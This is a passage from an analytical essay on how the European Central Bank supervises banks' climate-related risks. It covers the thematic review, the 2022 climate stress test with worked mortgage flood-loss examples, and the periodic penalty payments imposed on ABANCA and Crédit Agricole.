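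The bank and its supervisor may still disagree about which metrics are "adequate", but they would be arguing about a document both can read.

The review had almost no effect on capital. It changed the SREP scores of a few banks, and in November the ECB pointed out that these scores affect Pillar 2 capital requirements. But the ECB's later report on the SREP stated that the changes had not raised overall requirements.

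In the same cycle, the ECB did raise capital requirements for 24 banks that had not set aside enough money for old bad loans, a shortfall it could calculate. It also raised them for a few banks with very high exposures to heavily indebted companies or highly deficient controls on such lending. Poor controls could therefore justify a higher capital requirement, even without a precise estimate of the loss. The ECB held back on climate risk partly by choice. It had told banks that it would not turn the review's findings directly into capital requirements across the board.

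Several banks missed the March 2023 deadline, and the ECB responded with binding decisions. In *You have to know your risks to manage them*, Elderson (2024) reported that by May 2024 most banks had drawn up materiality assessments in line with the ECB's expectations.

### What a comparison of peers can establish

Comparing banks with their peers can show what is feasible. Supervisors found leading practices in 25 of the 30 areas they examined, and a quarter of the banks had at least one such practice.

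The ECB's *Good practices for climate-related and environmental risk management* (2022), a companion to the review's results, describes 26 practices from more than 25 banks of various sizes. One bank combines natural hazard maps with data on building types by postcode to estimate damage to the property that secures its loans, allowing for flood defences and similar protection. Banks had complained about missing data since the 2020 consultation, but once one lender has built such a model, others in comparable markets have a much weaker case for having no estimate at all.

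Supervisors reached several of the most important findings without comparing banks with their peers. When they found that a bank had exempted a polluter from a policy the bank had set itself, they were checking its conduct against that policy. To find that no bank had covered all its material risk drivers, they needed an outside standard, because a ranking shows only how banks compare with each other. The ECB took that standard from its guide and from a list of the ways climate change can cause losses.

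Neither method can show how large the risk is. Suppose ten similar banks will each lose an average of €10 million a year to floods, but their own estimates range from €1 million to €3 million. A supervisor who compares them will press the banks with the lowest estimates to raise them. If all ten end up at €3 million, the sector will look more consistent and more prudent, but every bank will still be underestimating its losses by 70%.

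The ECB nevertheless concluded that banks "significantly underestimate the breadth and magnitude" of the risks. It had direct evidence on breadth, because supervisors could see which drivers and portfolios were missing. It had to infer that banks underestimated magnitude, since an estimate that leaves out some risks will be too low unless the bank has overestimated the ones it included. That inference is reasonable, but many banks had no estimate to apply it to, as only about a fifth had quantified the effect of climate-related risks on their capital adequacy.

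A similar difficulty arose where banks did have numbers. Some banks use their own models, with supervisory approval, to set the risk weights on their loans. A quarter of these banks had included climate-related risks in their models, and in most cases the effect on the final figures appeared negligible. The risk to those loans may have been small, or the models may have been bad at detecting it. Comparing banks does not help to decide between these explanations if most of them get the same answer.

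The review exposed some of the sector's shared weaknesses. Fewer than 5% of banks systematically checked whether they had enough staff and money to manage C&E risks, and none had set risk indicators consistently across the whole bank. Supervisors found these gaps because they had thought to ask about them. An omission that the banks and the ECB had in common would be much harder to find. For instance, the drivers in the ECB's published list are single hazards or pressures, such as storms or water stress. A bank could cover every driver on the list and still miss the risk of a drought followed by torrential rain, or of insurers withdrawing from a region.

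Banks also rely on many of the same sources, which makes shared errors more likely. The good practices in the ECB's compendium draw on scenarios from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors. They also use hazard maps and ratings from outside providers. If twenty banks reach the same conclusion from the same flood map, their agreement adds little to the evidence from the map itself.

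Without such a source, banks rely on judgement. One bank in the compendium asked experts for the lowest, highest and median plausible losses from damage to its reputation, then adjusted the figures in workshops. The ECB warned that following the practices it described would not necessarily meet its expectations, and said it expected the practices to mature. Even so, publishing them as examples to follow probably encouraged banks to become more alike. That helps the weakest banks, but if a widely copied method has a flaw, more banks will have the same flaw.

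Information from outside the banks offers some protection. In the power-company example, the supervisor could have used the production data to challenge the company's lenders even if all of them had rated it as safe. Such checks work best for facts about the present or near future, such as how many coal plants a company owns or is building. They help less with predicting how often a river will flood in 2040, because the supervisor depends on much the same science as the banks.

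The IMF's *Euro Area* (2025), a review of euro-area supervision against the Basel Committee's core principles, found that the ECB and national authorities assessed their priority areas thoroughly and had been effective in improving banks' risk management. It named climate-related risk as one of these areas. This supports the view that the ECB's pressure changed how banks work. But the core principles are standards for good supervision, so this review is also mainly about process and does not establish that the banks' estimates of their climate losses are roughly accurate.

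## The 2022 climate stress test and the limits of loss estimates

The ECB learned a good deal from the thematic review about how banks managed climate risk, but little about how much they could lose from it. It asked them for estimates of those losses in a separate exercise, a stress test, in the first half of 2022. A stress test calculates what a bank would lose if a specified set of bad events happened. EU law requires the ECB to run one every year, and for 2022 it chose climate change as the subject. It published the results in *2022 climate risk stress test* (2022) that July, four months before those of the thematic review.

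The ECB wrote the scenarios and calculation rules, and banks estimated their losses with their own models. ECB staff then questioned the results in three rounds between March and June, comparing each bank with its peers, and sometimes made a bank redo part of its work. Unlike in regular stress tests, they did not add more cautious figures of their own, because the ECB meant the exercise mainly as a way for banks and supervisors to learn.

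### What the ECB asked for

| Module | What banks supplied | Banks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers to a questionnaire about their own climate stress testing | 104 |
| 2 | Income from 22 high-emission industries, and the emissions of their largest clients in each | 104 |
| 3 | Projected losses under common scenarios | 41 |

The ECB restricted the third module to more advanced banks, so the loss figures come from the banks best prepared to produce them.

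The questionnaire tested Expectation 11 of the guide, on stress testing. Only 41% of the banks had included climate risk in their stress-testing framework by the end of 2021. Of those, about 40% did not consider the results when carrying out their business strategy, and only 19% used them in granting loans. Almost all had a process for validating the framework, but at three-quarters of them the department that had built it also validated it. The slides that accompanied the report, also titled *2022 climate risk stress test* (2022), put the number of banks with a framework at 43. Only 14 of the 43 had detailed data on where their corporate clients' main plants were, which a bank needs to tell which clients a flood would reach.

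In the second module, the 22 industries accounted for 65% of the median bank's interest income from non-financial companies. A large share is unsurprising, because the industries include construction, retail and real estate and make up about 54% of the EU economy. The industries among them with very high emissions relative to their revenue brought in 21% of the income that banks reported. The risk in that 21% depends on whether the clients have workable plans to cut their emissions, and 28 of the 43 banks had no data on such plans.

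Banks also gave widely different figures for the Scope 3 emissions of the same company, because they used different estimation methods or bought data from different providers. Banks that disagreed this much about a company's current emissions were unlikely to agree on its debt, earnings and emissions in 2050.

### The scenarios

The ECB adapted most of its scenarios from those of the Network for Greening the Financial System.

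| Scenario | Period | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term disorderly transition | 2022–2024 | Carbon prices rise sharply and at once |
| Flood | 2022 | Severe floods across Europe cause €100 billion of damage |
| Drought and heat | 2022 | A heatwave lowers productivity, mainly in farming and construction |
| Orderly transition | To 2050 | Governments tighten policy early and gradually, and warming stops at 1.5°C |
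| Disorderly transition | To 2050 | Governments wait until 2030, then act abruptly, and warming stays below 2°C |
| Hot house world | To 2050 | Governments adopt no new policies, and the world is heading for about 3°C |

The ECB moved some events earlier to fit a bank's horizon. For the short-term transition, it took the rise in carbon prices from a scenario in which governments act only after 2030 and moved it to 2022–2024. For the hot house world, it brought damage from the years 2050 to 2080 forward to 2040 and 2050. Even so, most of the loans in a 2050 projection do not exist yet, because the average bank loan lasts roughly nine years by the ECB's estimate. Banks could assume that they would change their lending during the 30-year scenarios, but they had to keep their balance sheets unchanged in the short ones.

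None of the scenarios included a recession. In the short-term transition scenario, mining output fell about 30% below the baseline, but the EU economy still grew by 7.4% over three years, compared with 10.5% without the shock. In the ECB's hot house world scenario, Europe's economy grew by 57% by 2050, only eight percentage points less than in the orderly transition. Most of that growth comes from assumptions about population, productivity and technology that the modellers applied to all three long-term scenarios.

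A useful comparison is the ECB's 2022 analysis of how Russia's war against Ukraine could affect the economy. In its worst case, gas prices rose almost as much as in the short-term transition, and oil prices rose less. But the ECB's staff also assumed persistent uncertainty and a loss of confidence, and they projected a long downturn. The difference between a growing and a shrinking economy therefore came mostly from assumptions other than energy prices.

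### How a flood becomes a loan loss

For the flood scenario, the ECB sorted Europe's regions into four levels of flood risk and set a fall in house prices for each, from 4% in minor-risk areas to 45% in high-risk ones. Banks applied these falls to the homes securing their mortgages, which raised their loss given default and therefore their expected loss.

This example again uses 1,000 mortgages of €200,000, each on a house worth €250,000, with 1% of the borrowers defaulting and the bank getting 70% of a house's value when it sells the house. The table varies only the flood-risk level of the area.

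| Flood-risk level | Fall in price | House value | Debt as share of value | Loss per default | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flood | 0% | €250,000 | 80% | €25,000 | €250,000 |
| Minor | 4% | €240,000 | 83% | €32,000 | €320,000 |
| Low | 10% | €225,000 | 89% | €42,500 | €425,000 |
| Medium | 19% | €202,500 | 99% | €58,250 | €582,500 |
| High | 45% | €137,500 | 145% | €103,750 | €1,037,500 |

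With the same loans, borrowers and formula, the flood adds €70,000 to the expected loss if the houses are in a minor-risk area and €787,500 if they are in a high-risk one, about eleven times as much. A bank can easily get the risk level wrong for a particular house, because the ECB assigned levels to whole regions and flood risk can change within a few kilometres.

The ECB noticed that banks' projections did not always distinguish clearly between medium-risk and high-risk areas. If a bank used the medium figure for houses in a high-risk area, it would miss 58% of the extra loss. This calculation assumes the 45% is correct, but that number is also an estimate.

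For a coal-power company, a higher carbon price cuts profits and so raises the probability of default. *Good practices for advancing climate and nature-related risk management* (Elderson, 2026) describes how some banks now estimate the effect on each client's financial ratios, then enter the adjusted ratios into their ordinary rating systems to get a new probability of default.

Few banks could do this in 2022. Most adapted an existing credit model, often with the carbon price as its only climate variable. The ECB considered about 10% of the 41 banks relatively advanced. Another 10% or so left out climate factors and projected their losses from general economic variables, as they would in any other stress test.

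### What the €70 billion means

The 41 banks projected losses of €53 billion in the short-term transition scenario and €17 billion in the flood and drought scenarios, about €70 billion in total. The ECB warned in its press release, *Banks must sharpen their focus on climate risk* (2022), that the total significantly understated the risk. The calculation covered only about a third of the banks' exposures. It left out recessions and second-round effects, such as a flooded factory laying off workers who then miss mortgage payments. Data were scarce, the models captured climate factors crudely, and supervisors had not corrected the results.

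Tripling the total to €210 billion to account for the missing two-thirds would assume that the remaining exposures are as sensitive to climate as the ones the ECB selected, which nobody had tested.

Some of the errors made the loss estimates too high instead. Fewer than a quarter of banks counted private insurance in their flood projections, and at half of those that did, it covered more than 50% of the damage to the property securing their loans. The ECB acknowledged that leaving out insurance and public disaster relief probably overstated the losses from drought and heat. The €70 billion also combines three separate scenarios of different lengths, so it is not the projected loss from any one scenario. The ECB was probably right that the total was too low, because so much was missing, but the exercise does not show how far off it was.

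The design of the tests also made it almost certain that this figure would be smaller than the losses in the regular stress test, which includes a long recession and covers all of a bank's credit exposures. The previous year's regular test produced almost €400 billion of losses at 50 banks, according to Sustainable Investor's *ECB climate stress tests find bank practices lacking*. Comparing the totals could therefore mislead someone into thinking that climate change was a fairly minor threat.

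The 30-year projections were the strongest reason to doubt the models. Banks projected the lowest losses for the orderly transition, as expected, but in all three scenarios they put loan losses per decade between about 0.15% and 0.2% of the loans on which borrowers were still paying. Default probabilities hardly differed between the orderly and disorderly transitions in any industry except mining, even though the scenarios' effects varied widely across industries. Loss given default barely changed with the greater physical damage in the hot house world.

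Being free to change their lending helped banks keep these losses down. In the hot house world, they projected about half as much lending to the power industry as in the orderly transition. For some high-emission industries, the resulting losses were even lower than in the orderly case. One bank can plan to leave an industry before the trouble starts, but if all 41 plan to, other lenders must take over the loans, or the companies will struggle to refinance and may default sooner.

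Projected losses on shares and bonds held for trading were also very small, and hedges turned the loss on shares into a gain. The ECB suspected that the models were missing something. If a bank's loss estimate barely changes when the scenario changes a great deal, the supervisor has found a defect in the model and can ask the bank to fix it without knowing the correct figure.

### Why the results did not set capital requirements

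After a regular stress test, the ECB uses the projected fall in a bank's capital to help set that bank's Pillar 2 guidance. In the climate test, it did not calculate a fall in capital. The ECB explained that banks and supervisors were still at an early stage of understanding how climate risks could affect banks, and it ruled out any direct effect on the guidance. It used the findings in the SREP only as evidence of how well banks managed climate risk. The Bank of England and the US Federal Reserve also ran climate scenario exercises without setting capital requirements from them.

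Tying capital requirements directly to banks' loss estimates would have rewarded bad models. Suppose two banks hold identical mortgages in a high-risk flood area. One checks every address and reports €800,000 of extra losses, while the other uses a model with no climate variable and reports none. Only the careful bank would have to hold more capital, which would give it a reason to use a cruder model next time. In a regular stress test, supervisors can use long records of past defaults to challenge an implausibly low figure, but they had much less evidence on climate losses.

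The drawback was that a bank could submit a poor estimate with few immediate consequences. The ECB gave each bank individual feedback and expected it to improve, but small projected losses faced less scrutiny than they would have if capital had depended on them.

The ECB added a climate analysis to the 2025 EU-wide stress test and found that the banks most exposed to climate losses may differ from those that look weakest in the main test. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that coordinates the EU-wide test, will include climate risk in it for the first time in 2027. EBA (2026) announced that 63 banks would take part and that the climate module would not affect the core results. The EBA's draft method, *2027 EU-wide stress test* (2026), requires banks to assume a static balance sheet, so they cannot reduce their projected losses by planning to leave an industry.

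### How far banks had come by the end of 2024

Elderson reported in July 2025 that all banks had included climate risk in their stress-testing frameworks by the ECB's final deadline at the end of 2024, up from 41% in 2022. But three-quarters did not cover all their material climate and nature-related risk drivers in the ICAAP, and only a third explicitly included climate risk in their capital plans.

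Suppose the stress test estimated a flood loss of €1 million for the bank with 1,000 mortgages. In the ICAAP, the bank would decide how much capital it needed to cover such a loss. In its capital plan, it would work out where that capital would come from over the next few years, for example by keeping more of its profits and paying a smaller dividend. Shareholders would bear a cost only at this last step, which two-thirds of banks had not taken.

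At most a quarter of banks had complete coverage in the ICAAP, so some of the third with climate risk in their capital plans must have used an incomplete estimate. The rise from 41% to 100% also counts every bank that includes climate risk in its framework, however well it does so. Elderson noted that some frameworks still left out material drivers or relevant portfolios, and some did not cover nature-related risks. In a speech that October, *From charting the course to staying the course* (2025), he said only that the vast majority of banks had frameworks "to start quantifying some capital needs".

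Some banks have improved their methods a good deal since 2022. They now map the exact location of individual buildings and simulate how long a flood or wildfire would interrupt a client's business. They then use the lost revenue and the damage to collateral to recalculate the probability of default and loss given default. A few banks have set aside capital for nature-related losses. Yet in May 2026 Elderson still described the methods for measuring physical and nature-related risks as "in their infancy", and thought they very likely underestimated the risks.

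### Precaution or measurement

Some economists doubt that better models will ever produce reliable figures. In *The green swan* (2020), a book published by the Bank for International Settlements, Bolton and colleagues compared climate shocks to Nassim Taleb's "black swans", extreme events that past data gave people no reason to expect. They argued that past data are just as useless for predicting climate shocks, but that some of these shocks are almost certain to come. In *Finance, climate-change and radical uncertainty* (2021), Chenet, Ryan-Collins and van Lerven made a related argument about radical uncertainty, in which people cannot attach probabilities to the possible outcomes and may not be able to list them all. For example, a bank that lends to a coal company does not know the odds of a carbon tax, and more data on past loans will not reveal them.

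If that is right, banks can't find the correct price for climate risk through scenario analysis and disclosure, however diligently they work. Chenet and colleagues therefore called on central banks and supervisors to act as a precaution, using their existing tools, including capital rules, to steer lending away from the most harmful activities without waiting for a loss estimate. Bolton and colleagues put more weight on coordination with governments, since central banks cannot bring about a transition alone.

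The 2022 results give this view some support, since 41 of the better-prepared banks projected almost the same losses under three very different scenarios. But crude models would produce that result even if the risk were measurable, so it does not show whether the uncertainty is permanent.

A supervisor who wants to act as a precaution has to decide which loans to target and how strongly to act. The ECB's 22 industries make up over half of the EU economy, and a capital surcharge on all of them would fall mostly on ordinary builders and shops. A surcharge on the power industry alone would also fall on wind farms. The ECB found that some development banks had large exposures to that industry but low overall carbon intensity, because they were financing renewables. A surcharge on coal mining would be easy to define, but it would not address the risk from mortgages on a flood plain.

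This reply is a strong argument against broad surcharges but a weaker one against narrow limits. A supervisor can be fairly confident that new thirty-year loans to coal mines are dangerous without knowing the expected loss to within a factor of ten. Bank regulation already includes a leverage ratio, which requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures regardless of measured risk, because regulators did not want to rely on risk weights alone.

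Those who want capital requirements to follow measured risk point out that capital exists to absorb losses. If no estimate of losses supports a requirement, a bank cannot show that it is too high, and politicians can use it for other purposes. Once a supervisor requires more capital for coal loans because coal is harmful, a government can demand a lower requirement for loans to wind farms because wind is useful. Wind farms can also go bankrupt, and a bank that had used the lower requirement would then have less capital to absorb the losses.

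This position wrongly treats an unmeasured risk as zero. The banks that left climate factors out of their 2022 models would need no extra capital for climate risk and would have little reason to improve the models. The ECB has also raised requirements without waiting for a precise figure, as it did for banks with very poor controls on lending to heavily indebted companies.

A more modest argument for measurement is that making even a rough estimate makes a bank's judgement more disciplined. To fill in the flood table for its own mortgages, a bank has to find out where the houses are and what they are worth, and someone else can check both. Elderson reported that banks had used stress tests of physical risk to decide where to collect better data first, which does not require an accurate total. But people may forget how rough the estimate was. A board that sees a small flood loss may decide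 that no more work is needed, and if every bank has used the same scenario, comparing their results won't expose the error. Reporting a range helps, and so does waiting until the models improve before using the estimate to set capital requirements. This is roughly what the ECB did, and it seems the better course for estimates as insensitive as those of 2022, provided that supervisors can compel banks to improve them in some other way.

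A stress test can also start from a fixed loss and work back to what could cause it. *ECB publishes results of 2026 geopolitical risk reverse stress test* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes how the ECB did this for geopolitical risk in 2026. The ECB set a fall of three percentage points in the CET1 ratio, which is a bank's CET1 capital as a share of its risk-weighted assets. The 110 banks in the test then had to design severe but plausible scenarios that would cause that fall.

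The same can be done with the 1,000 mortgages. Suppose the bank holds €5.6 million of capital against them. With the ECB's price falls, 54 defaults would use up that capital in a high-risk area, 97 in a medium-risk area and 175 in a minor-risk area. In a normal year, ten households default. The calculation doesn't require knowing the chance of a flood, and the bank's managers can then discuss whether a flood that closed the town's main employer could push 54 households into default. Their answer would be too imprecise to set a capital requirement, but it could justify ordering the bank to find out how many of the 1,000 owners have flood insurance.

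## The penalties on ABANCA and Crédit Agricole

By the spring of 2023, the ECB had spent more than two years publishing expectations and writing to banks, but some banks still had no adequate materiality assessment. It ordered these banks to complete one by a set date, and told most of them that they would owe money for each day they were late. The ECB has announced penalties for two of them. ABANCA, a Spanish bank, had to pay €187,650, and Crédit Agricole, one of the largest banks in France, €7,551,050.

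### From a letter to a daily payment

Suppose the bank with 1,000 coastal mortgages had never looked up where the houses were. In late 2022 the ECB would have sent it a letter listing this as a shortcoming and setting a deadline. The letter was not binding, so the bank would have owed no penalty for ignoring it. After the general March 2023 deadline for materiality assessments, its supervisors would have found its submission inadequate and drafted a binding decision.

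The bank could comment on the draft. Elderson (2024), in *Preparing for the next decade of European banking supervision*, told an audience of banks' lawyers that such comments had sometimes led the ECB to extend a deadline or turn a requirement into a recommendation.

The final decision ordered the bank to complete an assessment by a new date. If it did not, it faced periodic penalty payments, which accrue for each day a bank fails to comply with a binding ECB decision. The days counted from the new date until the bank complied. The ECB then took a second decision on whether the bank owed anything, and how much. The bank could challenge that decision before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

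Elderson called this sequence an escalation ladder. The ECB starts with a mild measure and moves to a stronger one if the bank does not act in time, though it can skip steps when a problem is urgent.

In July 2025 Elderson reported that the ECB had issued 28 binding decisions after the first deadline, 22 of which provided for possible penalty payments. After the second deadline, at the end of 2023, it issued binding decisions to nine banks, all with possible penalty payments, bringing the total number of such decisions to 31.

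Both announced payments were for missing the first deadline. The other 20 banks that faced possible payments after that deadline may have complied in time, the ECB may have decided not to charge them, or it may not have finished their cases. Elderson wrote in July 2025 that the ECB was still examining a small number of banks that might have been late, and that some dates set after the second deadline had not yet arrived.

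Elderson had already concluded in June 2024 that the pressure was effective, because most banks had by then submitted a meaningful assessment. The threat of payments probably helped, but banks were improving anyway, and the binding decisions may have been enough on their own. Six banks received a binding decision without the threat, but the ECB has not published how quickly they complied. Comparing them with the threatened banks could also mislead, because the ECB may have reserved the threat for the banks furthest behind.

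### The legal basis and the ceiling

The ECB could not have fined a bank directly for breaching Article 73 or 74 of the Capital Requirements Directive. A directive takes effect through national laws, and only national authorities can punish breaches of those laws, at the ECB's request, according to *Sanctions*, the ECB's page on how it penalises banks. But the ECB can itself penalise a bank for breaching an ECB decision. Addressing a decision to a single bank turned a general duty under national law into a specific duty with a deadline, which the ECB could enforce itself.

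The power to charge the bank comes from three EU regulations.

| Provision | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Article 18(7), Regulation 1024/2013 | Allows the ECB to impose fines or periodic penalty payments on a bank that does not comply with an ECB regulation or decision |
| Article 4a, Regulation 2532/98 | Limits the payments to 5% of the bank's average daily turnover for each day of the breach, for at most six months |
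| Article 129, Regulation 468/2014 | Requires a continuing breach, a calculation for each day, and a payment that is effective and proportionate |

The most the ECB can charge per day is therefore:

daily ceiling = 5% × annual turnover ÷ 365

For a bank with an annual turnover of €1 billion, that is about €137,000 a day. Over six months the total could reach €25 million, or 2.5% of annual turnover, a percentage that is the same for a bank of any size. If the bank still has not complied after six months, the payments stop, but the ECB can take further action, as the law firm A&L Goodbody points out. In May 2024 Elderson mentioned higher Pillar 2 capital requirements as another possible response to climate risks that a bank does not manage properly.

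Under Article 129, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 129 Procedural rules applicable to periodic penalty payments* (2014), periodic penalty payments cannot start to accrue until the ECB has given the bank its reasons in writing. A bank therefore cannot owe these penalties for the years when the guide was its only instruction.

### Compelling a bank and punishing it

EU law distinguishes these two payments from fines, although newspapers called them fines. A fine is a single amount that a bank pays as a sanction. The ECB uses sanctions to punish a breach, even one that has ended, and to deter others. A sanction can reach 10% of annual turnover, or twice the profit the bank made or the loss it avoided through the breach. An independent unit within the ECB investigates the case first.

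A periodic penalty payment can apply only while a breach continues. *Council Regulation (EC) No 2532/98* (Council of the European Union, 1998) defines these payments as made "either as a punishment, or with a view to forcing" a bank to comply. Article 129 mentions only forcing compliance. The investigating unit has no part in the procedure, according to *ECB's enforcement framework*, a presentation by a senior ECB lawyer (Ugena, 2025). The ECB also leaves the two climate payments out of its public list of sanctions.

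ABANCA has received both kinds of penalty. The ECB's *Imposition of an administrative penalty on ABANCA Corporación Bancaria, S.A* (2022) records a penalty of €3,145,000 for failing to report a serious cyber incident within two hours in February 2019. The bank could not undo the missed deadline, so the penalty could only punish it and deter others. But the climate assessment was still useful when late, and a daily charge gave ABANCA a reason to finish it. The cyber penalty was about 17 times as large as the climate payment.

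The ECB charged both banks long after they had complied, when there was nothing left to compel. The pressure to comply had come from the earlier decision, which set a charge for each day of delay. If the ECB had then waived the debt, the next bank to receive such a decision would have had less reason to take it seriously. In practice, the final payment therefore also deters other banks, even though the ECB does not classify it as a punishment.

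### The two cases

The ECB (2025) announced ABANCA's payment in November 2025, and the ECB (2026) announced Crédit Agricole's three months later.

| | ABANCA | Crédit Agricole |
|---|---|---|
| Binding decision | 1 December 2023 | 8 February 2024 |
| Date by which the bank had to comply | 31 March 2024 | 31 May 2024 |
| Full days late | 65 | 75 |
| Payment announced | 10 November 2025 | 13 February 2026 |
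| Total payment | €187,650 | €7,551,050 |
| Average per day | About €2,900 | About €100,700 |
| From the 2020 guide to the announcement | Almost 5 years | 5 years and 2 months |
| From the general deadline of March 2023 | 31 months | 34 months |
| From the date in the binding decision | 19 months | 20 months |

Both banks had failed to meet similar requirements to strengthen how they identified the material C&E risks they faced or might face. In *Overall amount of periodic penalty payments to be paid by Crédit Agricole* (2026), the ECB explained that it had considered the severity and duration of the breach and the bank's average daily turnover. It did not publish the turnover figure or the weight it gave each factor. Crédit Agricole's daily penalty rate was 35 times ABANCA's, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference is due to Crédit Agricole's size.

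Both payments were clearly far below the legal maximum. ABANCA's €2,900 a day would have been the maximum only for a bank with a turnover of about €21 million a year. Most banks under direct ECB supervision have more than €30 billion in assets, and a bank of that size with that turnover would take in only seven cents a year for every €100 of assets. Crédit Agricole's daily rate would have been the maximum for a turnover of about €735 million, which is also far too low for one of Europe's biggest banks. For illustration, if ABANCA's turnover was €1 billion and Crédit Agricole's was €20 billion, the ECB charged ABANCA about 2% of the maximum and Crédit Agricole less than 4%.

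Even a small daily penalty can exceed what a bank saves by delaying. If an assessment costs €2 million and the bank earns 4% a year on money it has not yet spent, each day of delay saves it about €220. ABANCA's average daily penalty was 13 times that. This comparison assumes that the bank must eventually do the work and could do it faster if it tried. If the bank is waiting for data that only its clients have, the penalty makes the delay more expensive but may not shorten it.

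The ECB's process took much longer than the delays it penalised. For ABANCA, the general deadline came 28 months after the guide, the binding decision eight months after that, and the deadline set in the decision another four months later. If the bank's 65 days of lateness ran without a break, it complied in early June 2024, and the ECB announced the penalty 17 months later. On the same assumption, Crédit Agricole complied in mid-August 2024, and the ECB announced that bank's penalty 18 months later.

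Part of the explanation may be that it is harder to establish how long an assessment was inadequate than how long it was missing. Supervisors had to judge whether each bank's document was good enough and, if not, on which day it became so, and they also had to hear the bank's side. But when the ECB's final deadline for full alignment with the guide passed at the end of 2024, no bank had yet had to pay a penalty. Ugena recommended periodic penalty payments as well suited to getting problems fixed on time, but acknowledged that they had played a limited role so far.

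### What the banks replied

ABANCA attributed the delay to an error in a 2023 report on how it identified risks in its portfolios. CeFPro's *ECB Issues First-Ever Climate Risk Fine to Abanca* (2025) reports that the bank also said this happened while it was implementing new rules, and that the ECB did not question its commitment to sustainability. The last point was true but did not address the reason for the penalty, which was poor risk identification.

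Crédit Agricole objected more strongly. Inquirer's *ECB fines French bank for climate risk failures* (2026) quoted the bank's statement of "incomprehension". The bank argued that the case concerned only a small part of its work, that it already accounted for climate risks in its models, and that the level of detail the ECB wanted had required extensive work. It also said that climate risk was "immaterial at the Credit Agricole group level".

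That last claim could be correct. A large bank lends to many industries in many places, so a flood that would ruin a local lender may hardly affect the large bank's results. But the guide requires banks to support such a conclusion with evidence, and the ECB had found that for 75 days Crédit Agricole lacked an appropriate basis for identifying whether it faced material risks. The bank's later statement may rest on the improved assessment, which is not public.

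A risk that is small for a banking group can be large for one part of it. A group might have €1 trillion of loans, including €10 billion of mortgages on one flood plain, all held by a regional subsidiary with €3 billion of capital. A flood that caused losses of 5% on those mortgages would cost €500 million, which is 0.05% of the group's loans but a sixth of the subsidiary's capital. An assessment made only at group level would miss this, so a supervisor has good reason to ask for more detail. The example does not show how much detail is enough, and the ECB has not published what it asked of Crédit Agricole.

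A bank may also call a risk immaterial because it assumes that insurance or some other measure protects it. In May 2024 Elderson criticised banks that took such measures into account while they were still deciding which risks they had. A bank that does this may leave floods off its list of risks, and then nobody checks whether the insurance cover lasts. Elderson wanted banks to identify the risk first and then judge how well the protection works. No public information shows whether Crédit Agricole had made this mistake.

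According to Elderson, about 90% of banks considered C&E risks material by the end of 2023. Crédit Agricole's different conclusion was unusual but not necessarily wrong, because other banks had different portfolios and knew which answer their supervisors found easier to accept.

### Court challenges

Lawyers expected some banks to sue. René Smits, an emeritus law professor at the University of Amsterdam, described two possible arguments in Central Banking's *Lawsuits looming against ECB's climate policy, expert says*, which appeared before the first penalty payment. A bank could claim that the ECB had no power to dictate how banks include climate risk in their risk management, or that the ECB had not properly consulted the bank before imposing a penalty. Smits disagreed with the first argument. He also suspected that some banks had already gone to the Administrative Board of Review, an independent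 panel that reviews the ECB's supervisory decisions at a bank's request.

The first argument is in effect that the ECB had turned non-binding guidance into law. The ECB could answer, as it did in 2020, that the duty was already law, and add that its decision only applied this duty to one bank. The law firm Jones Day, in its note to banks *ECB Climate-Related Enforcement* (2026), considered such challenges particularly complex and the threshold for success high.

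The ECB's record in court supports the same conclusion. Elderson counted 98 cases in the ECB's first ten years as a supervisor, and reported that the courts had upheld its use of supervisory powers in most of them. In 2020 the EU's General Court annulled a group of decisions about banks' commitments to deposit guarantee schemes and the fund for failing banks, because the ECB had not examined how each bank was managing and covering the risk. The ECB then did that examination, issued new decisions, and won when banks challenged them. A climate decision that merely repeated the guide might fail for the same reason, but one that identified the gaps in a particular bank's assessment would be much easier to defend.

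Crédit Agricole had experience of such litigation. According to the ECB's *Published sanctions and statistics*, the bank and two of its subsidiaries received penalties totalling €4.8 million in 2018 for breaching capital rules. Those penalties were later annulled, and in 2022 the ECB imposed new ones that came to only €35,000 less. A court that reviews a periodic penalty payment can also change the amount, so Crédit Agricole could have argued for a smaller payment even if it had no defence on the breach.

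A bank has two months to bring such a case. By early December 2026, neither bank appeared to have publicly challenged its penalty in court, and there was no sign of a third climate penalty. Crédit Agricole may have accepted the ECB's reasoning, or it may have decided that €7.6 million was not worth a lawsuit against its own supervisor. No judge seems to have ruled on whether the ECB can penalize a bank for an inadequate climate assessment.

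### A documented assessment as the target

The ECB penalised the two banks for not having an adequate assessment of their climate risks, and it published no finding about how much either could lose. A bank with very safe loans could therefore have owed the same payment for lacking an assessment, while one with dangerous loans would have owed nothing if it had assessed them thoroughly.

This was partly because the ECB could prove a gap in a bank's assessment much more easily than it could prove that the bank had too much climate risk. To penalise a bank for excessive risk, it would have needed a limit and a reliable way to measure the bank's position against it. It had set no limit, and the 2022 stress test had shown how unreliable the loss estimates were. A court would have had little basis for choosing between the ECB's estimate and a lower one from the bank's own model.

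There is also a practical case for starting with the assessment, since most of the other expectations depend on it. By May 2024, each expectation in the guide had been met by at least one bank, so none of them was impossible to meet.

Elderson argued more broadly that supervisors should act on weak management before it produces losses, and cited Silicon Valley Bank, an American bank that failed in March 2023. The bank had repeatedly broken its own limits on interest-rate risk. Its managers did not deal with the problem adequately, and supervisors did not escalate their concerns until it was too late. When interest rates rose, the bank's securities lost value, and it had to sell them at a loss to repay depositors. The case is a good argument for acting on warnings, but it does not establish that a bank with a poor climate assessment is likely to suffer large climate losses. Interest-rate risk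 is fairly easy to measure, and the danger was already visible in Silicon Valley Bank's figures.

Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, takes nearly the opposite view of what supervisors should look at. Patomak's *Vice Chair Bowman Elaborates on Supervisory Priorities and Examination Approach* reports that she wants examiners to ask which vulnerabilities would cause a bank to fail, and not to concentrate on "documentation gaps" or poor attendance at committees. Crédit Agricole's risk staff could have worked on cyber security or bad loans in the hours they spent on a more detailed climate assessment. If climate risk really is immaterial for the group, the assessment was a poor use of their time.

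Bowman's test is hard to apply to climate risk because somebody has to find the vulnerabilities first. An examiner looking at interest rate risk can start from the bank's figures, but there may be no figures for flood risk until the bank has matched its loans to a map. Bowman's objection is much stronger once a bank has done this and found little, because further requests for finer detail add to the cost and are less likely to uncover a serious problem. The dispute therefore depends on how much Crédit Agricole had already done by May 2024, which the ECB's published decision is too brief to establish.

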